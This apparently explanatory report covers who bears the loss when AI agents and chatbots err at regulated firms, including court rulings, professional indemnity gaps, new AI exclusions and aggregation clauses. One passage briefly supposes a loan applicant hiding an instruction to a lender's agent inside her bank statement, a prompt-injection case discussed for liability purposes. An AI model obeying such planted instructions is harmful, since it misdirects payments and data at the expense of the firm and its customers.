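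Suing as a group is difficult in the UK. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to let one man claim data protection damages on behalf of millions of iPhone users without proving the harm to each of them. The 300 refused applicants would probably have to prove their losses individually, and few would find that worth the cost. They could still complain to the financial ombudsman for free.

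### The professional, the vendor and the developer

A client harmed by a professional's mistake usually sues the firm, which has to pay for its employees' negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain that this rule, called vicarious liability, generally doesn't cover software, because software can't commit a legal wrong. A lender is liable if its loan officer carelessly approves the wrong account, but if an AI agent does so on its own, a claimant has to show that the lender itself was careless, perhaps in how it tested or supervised the agent.

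Some duties are too important to delegate. The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that uses a supplier's diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust is liable to the patient even if the developer was at fault. The trust can then seek a contribution from the developer.

Professionals can be negligent in how they choose, test or supervise AI, and sometimes in not using it at all. Mills & Reeve cite the Taskforce's example of an auditor who fails to use AI to look for fraud in a very large set of similar transactions.

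The lender's claim against its software vendor depends on their contract. Most AI suppliers significantly limit their liability, according to Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees of £60,000, the lender could recover only that much of a £900,000 loss. The cap can also affect the lender's insurance, because professional indemnity policies commonly exclude losses where the firm has signed away its right to recover from someone else.

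Vendors may also face claims from people they have never dealt with. PYMNTS reports that a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells recruitment software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not find Workday liable.

The model's developer is the hardest party to hold liable. The Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are mostly unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. But it considers it "highly likely" that a system's developer, its deployer, or both would be liable for harm the system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A payment to the wrong account is easy to foresee, so the lender and the developer would probably argue about which of them should have prevented it. The developer could also argue that the loss is purely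 financial, but that argument would be much weaker if a patient had been injured.

If an applicant hides an instruction to the agent in her bank statement, her wrongdoing may relieve the developer of liability. The Taskforce compares such cases to a criminal's misuse of a knife, for which the manufacturer isn't generally liable. This defence is weaker for a company that could and should have prevented the misuse. That may well include a lender that lets an agent read strangers' documents and make payments.

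Claimants usually have to prove fault. The UK's strict liability for defective products covers physical goods, and the Taskforce thinks most AI software falls outside it. A new EU directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone refused a loan.

### What courts have decided

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. Other courts don't have to follow the decision.

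A German appeal court reached a similar conclusion about a medical practice on 12 May 2026. The practice's chatbot had falsely described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot was part of the business, not a third party, and that accurate training data was no defence (MME (2026)). The case was about misleading advertising, so the court prohibited the claims and didn't award damages to a patient. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment wasn't final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

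In China, a chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. Li (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* that the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise didn't express any legal intent and that the developer wasn't liable. The ruling doesn't necessarily conflict with the other two decisions, which concerned businesses using chatbots to talk to their own customers.

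DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision by June. A California statute already bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

All three decisions concern things a chatbot wrote. No court appears to have decided who bears the loss when an AI agent at a regulated firm makes a wrong payment, or how to divide the loss among the firm, the vendor and the model developer.

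### Why automated actions fit professional indemnity cover poorly

Professional indemnity (PI) insurance, known in the US as errors and omissions (E&O) cover, pays when a client claims that a professional's advice or service was negligent. It is well suited to AI drafting that a professional is meant to review. If a solicitor files an AI-drafted brief without checking it and the client loses money, the client has an ordinary negligence claim against the solicitor.

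Liability insurance doesn't cover the £8,000 payment, because the lender has lost its own money and nobody is making a claim against it. Crime insurance normally requires theft or fraud, and cyber insurance usually requires a security breach or a system failure. An agent that runs normally but picks the wrong account may not trigger either policy.

Cover is uncertain even when a customer claims. PI policies typically don't pay if the AI itself misinformed the customer, because of standard cyber exclusions, according to Law360's *AI chatbot liability gaps in UK professional indemnity and cyber insurance* (2025). The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, says cover depends on the policy's wording, and a broad cyber exclusion may not apply if the software was only incidental to the professional service. It suggests that an insurer might cover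 a person's failure to notice an AI error but not a fault in the firm's systems. These two cases roughly correspond to a person reviewing an AI's draft and an AI acting unattended.

The loan example could involve several policies:

| What goes wrong | Who loses first | Most likely policy | What the insurer might dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accountant signs a flawed AI draft | The client | PI | Little, unless the policy excludes AI |
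| The agent tells the applicant she has a loan when she doesn't | The applicant | PI | Whether software can give a professional service |
| The score wrongly refuses 300 people | The applicants | PI, if it covers data protection or discrimination claims | Whether lending decisions are covered, and how many claims there are |
| The agent sends her bank statements to a stranger | The applicant | Cyber | Whether a mistake by the firm's own software is a breach |
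| The agent pays the wrong account | The lender | Possibly crime or cyber | Whether there was a fraud or a system failure |

Technology E&O insurance, which covers failures in technology products and services, overlaps with professional indemnity (PI) insurance. *AI isn't just a tech issue* (2026), by WTW, a broker that sells these policies, gives an example. A consulting firm's AI tool missed a pending regulatory change, and a client overpaid for an acquisition and sued. The PI insurer paid, but it delayed the settlement by first questioning whether the firm's configuration of the tool made this a technology claim.

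The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* argues that which policy applies usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not on the technology. One faulty score could therefore lead to a privacy claim from one applicant and a discrimination claim from another, and the two claims could fall under different policies with different exclusions.

### New exclusions

Until recently, most insurers covered AI losses by default because their policies didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, quotes a definition that covers models trained on data that can create "content or responses". An agent built on a language model clearly meets it, while a credit score from a regression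 formula may not. But general liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so these exclusions barely affect a lender's cover for financial mistakes.

"Absolute" exclusions matter more to regulated firms. The American insurer Berkley introduced one in 2025 for E&O and directors' liability policies. In April, the lawyer Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, presented similar wording to a Lloyd's Market Association forum, which removes cover for any claim arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity". His specimen definition of AI covers predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so a policy with both this exclusion and this definition would exclude claims over a score, a draft or an agent's payment. The wording also excludes failures to detect AI content made by others, so a lender deceived by an AI-forged payslip could lose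 its cover even if it used no AI itself.

Such wording applies even if a person at the firm checks every draft. It is unclear how many insurers will use it. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quoted a lawyer who expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back to stay competitive. She knew of no leading case on how courts will interpret the exclusions. English solicitors have some protection, because their regulator limits the exclusions insurers can put in compulsory cover.

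### What insurers ask, and the policies they sell

Insurers' questions distinguish between uses better than the absolute exclusions do. Hopkins suggests asking who checks the output and what qualifications they have. Browne Jacobson would ask whether a firm uses AI for routine administration or to support professional advice, and whether a person always reviews important decisions. The Lloyd's Market Association adds questions about staff training and whether the firm has defined where AI shouldn't be used. None of the three lists includes a direct question about which payments or messages an agent can send without approval, or how quickly the firm could stop it.

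*The New Frontier*, by Schneider and Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh, proposes grading systems by their impact, how much they do without human approval, and how often their components change. Premiums could then rise with the number of decisions a system makes and fall for firms with better controls.

Insurers have little data to set such prices. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, members rated bad AI advice by professionals as the scenario with the greatest potential impact of the four analysed. Of those who answered questions on it, 58% thought a loss might reach the full policy limit, yet 89% thought firms' risk management was adequate. No scenario drew more than 19 responses, so the 58% represents at most 11 people. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because they had no claims data and didn't know how their customers used AI.

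Some companies now sell dedicated AI cover. AgentInsured, a website about this market, reports limits of $25 million or more through the specialist Armilla and $9.25 million through Testudo. It also says Beazley and QBE have capped AI-related payments in their cyber policies at about 10% of the total limit. The start-up Harbor plans to monitor customers' agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk itself, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Of these products, only Harbor's is aimed specifically at what agents do. "Most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies," Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, although her company sells a product for insurers that want to price AI risk.

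### One fault and many claims

One faulty score can lead to hundreds of claims. Professional indemnity (PI) policies usually contain an aggregation clause, which treats claims with a shared cause as one. The insurer then applies a single limit and a single excess, the amount the firm pays itself, to the combined claim.

Suppose the lender's policy has an excess of £10,000 per claim, a limit of £1 million per claim and a limit of £3 million for the year. The lender wrongly refuses 300 people because of its risk score, and each wins £3,000. An accountancy firm with a policy on the same terms uses an agent that repeats a tax error for 40 clients, costing each £200,000.

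| | Lender | Accountancy firm |
|---|---|---|
| Total claims | £900,000 | £8 million |
| Insurer pays if the claims are separate | Nothing | £3 million |
| Insurer pays if they count as one claim | £890,000 | £1 million |

If the lender's claims are treated as separate, each is smaller than the excess, so the lender recovers nothing. If they are linked, the insurer bears nearly the whole loss. The accountancy firm, by contrast, recovers more if its claims are separate. They would come to £7.6 million after the excess, and the insurer would pay up to the annual limit, leaving no cover for any other claim that year. If they count as one claim, the insurer pays only £1 million. The same clause can therefore help one firm and hurt another, and neither can choose its preferred reading after the loss.

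In *Spire Healthcare v Royal & Sun Alliance* (2022), the English Court of Appeal treated claims by hundreds of patients of one rogue surgeon as a single claim, which cut the hospital company's cover from £20 million to £10 million. Claims caused by one error in a scoring formula also seem to share a cause. An agent's errors are harder to classify. If the agent misreads a blurred payslip on one file and invents a document on another, the insurer might argue that both errors came from the lender's single decision to use it, while a lender with large claims would argue that they were unrelated. The Lloyd's Market Association warns that clauses combining related claims could be difficult to apply to an AI tool's repeated errors. The agent's audit trail would be important evidence because it can show whether the errors had the same cause.

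Limits in each policy don't protect an insurer if many of its customers use the same software. If it covers 50 lenders that all bought the faulty score, and each has a linked claim like the one above, it owes £44.5 million. Schneider and Szpruch warn that insurers haven't modelled or set aside money for this kind of exposure, which could make them insolvent. An insurer might therefore exclude AI altogether, even if it trusts each lender's controls.
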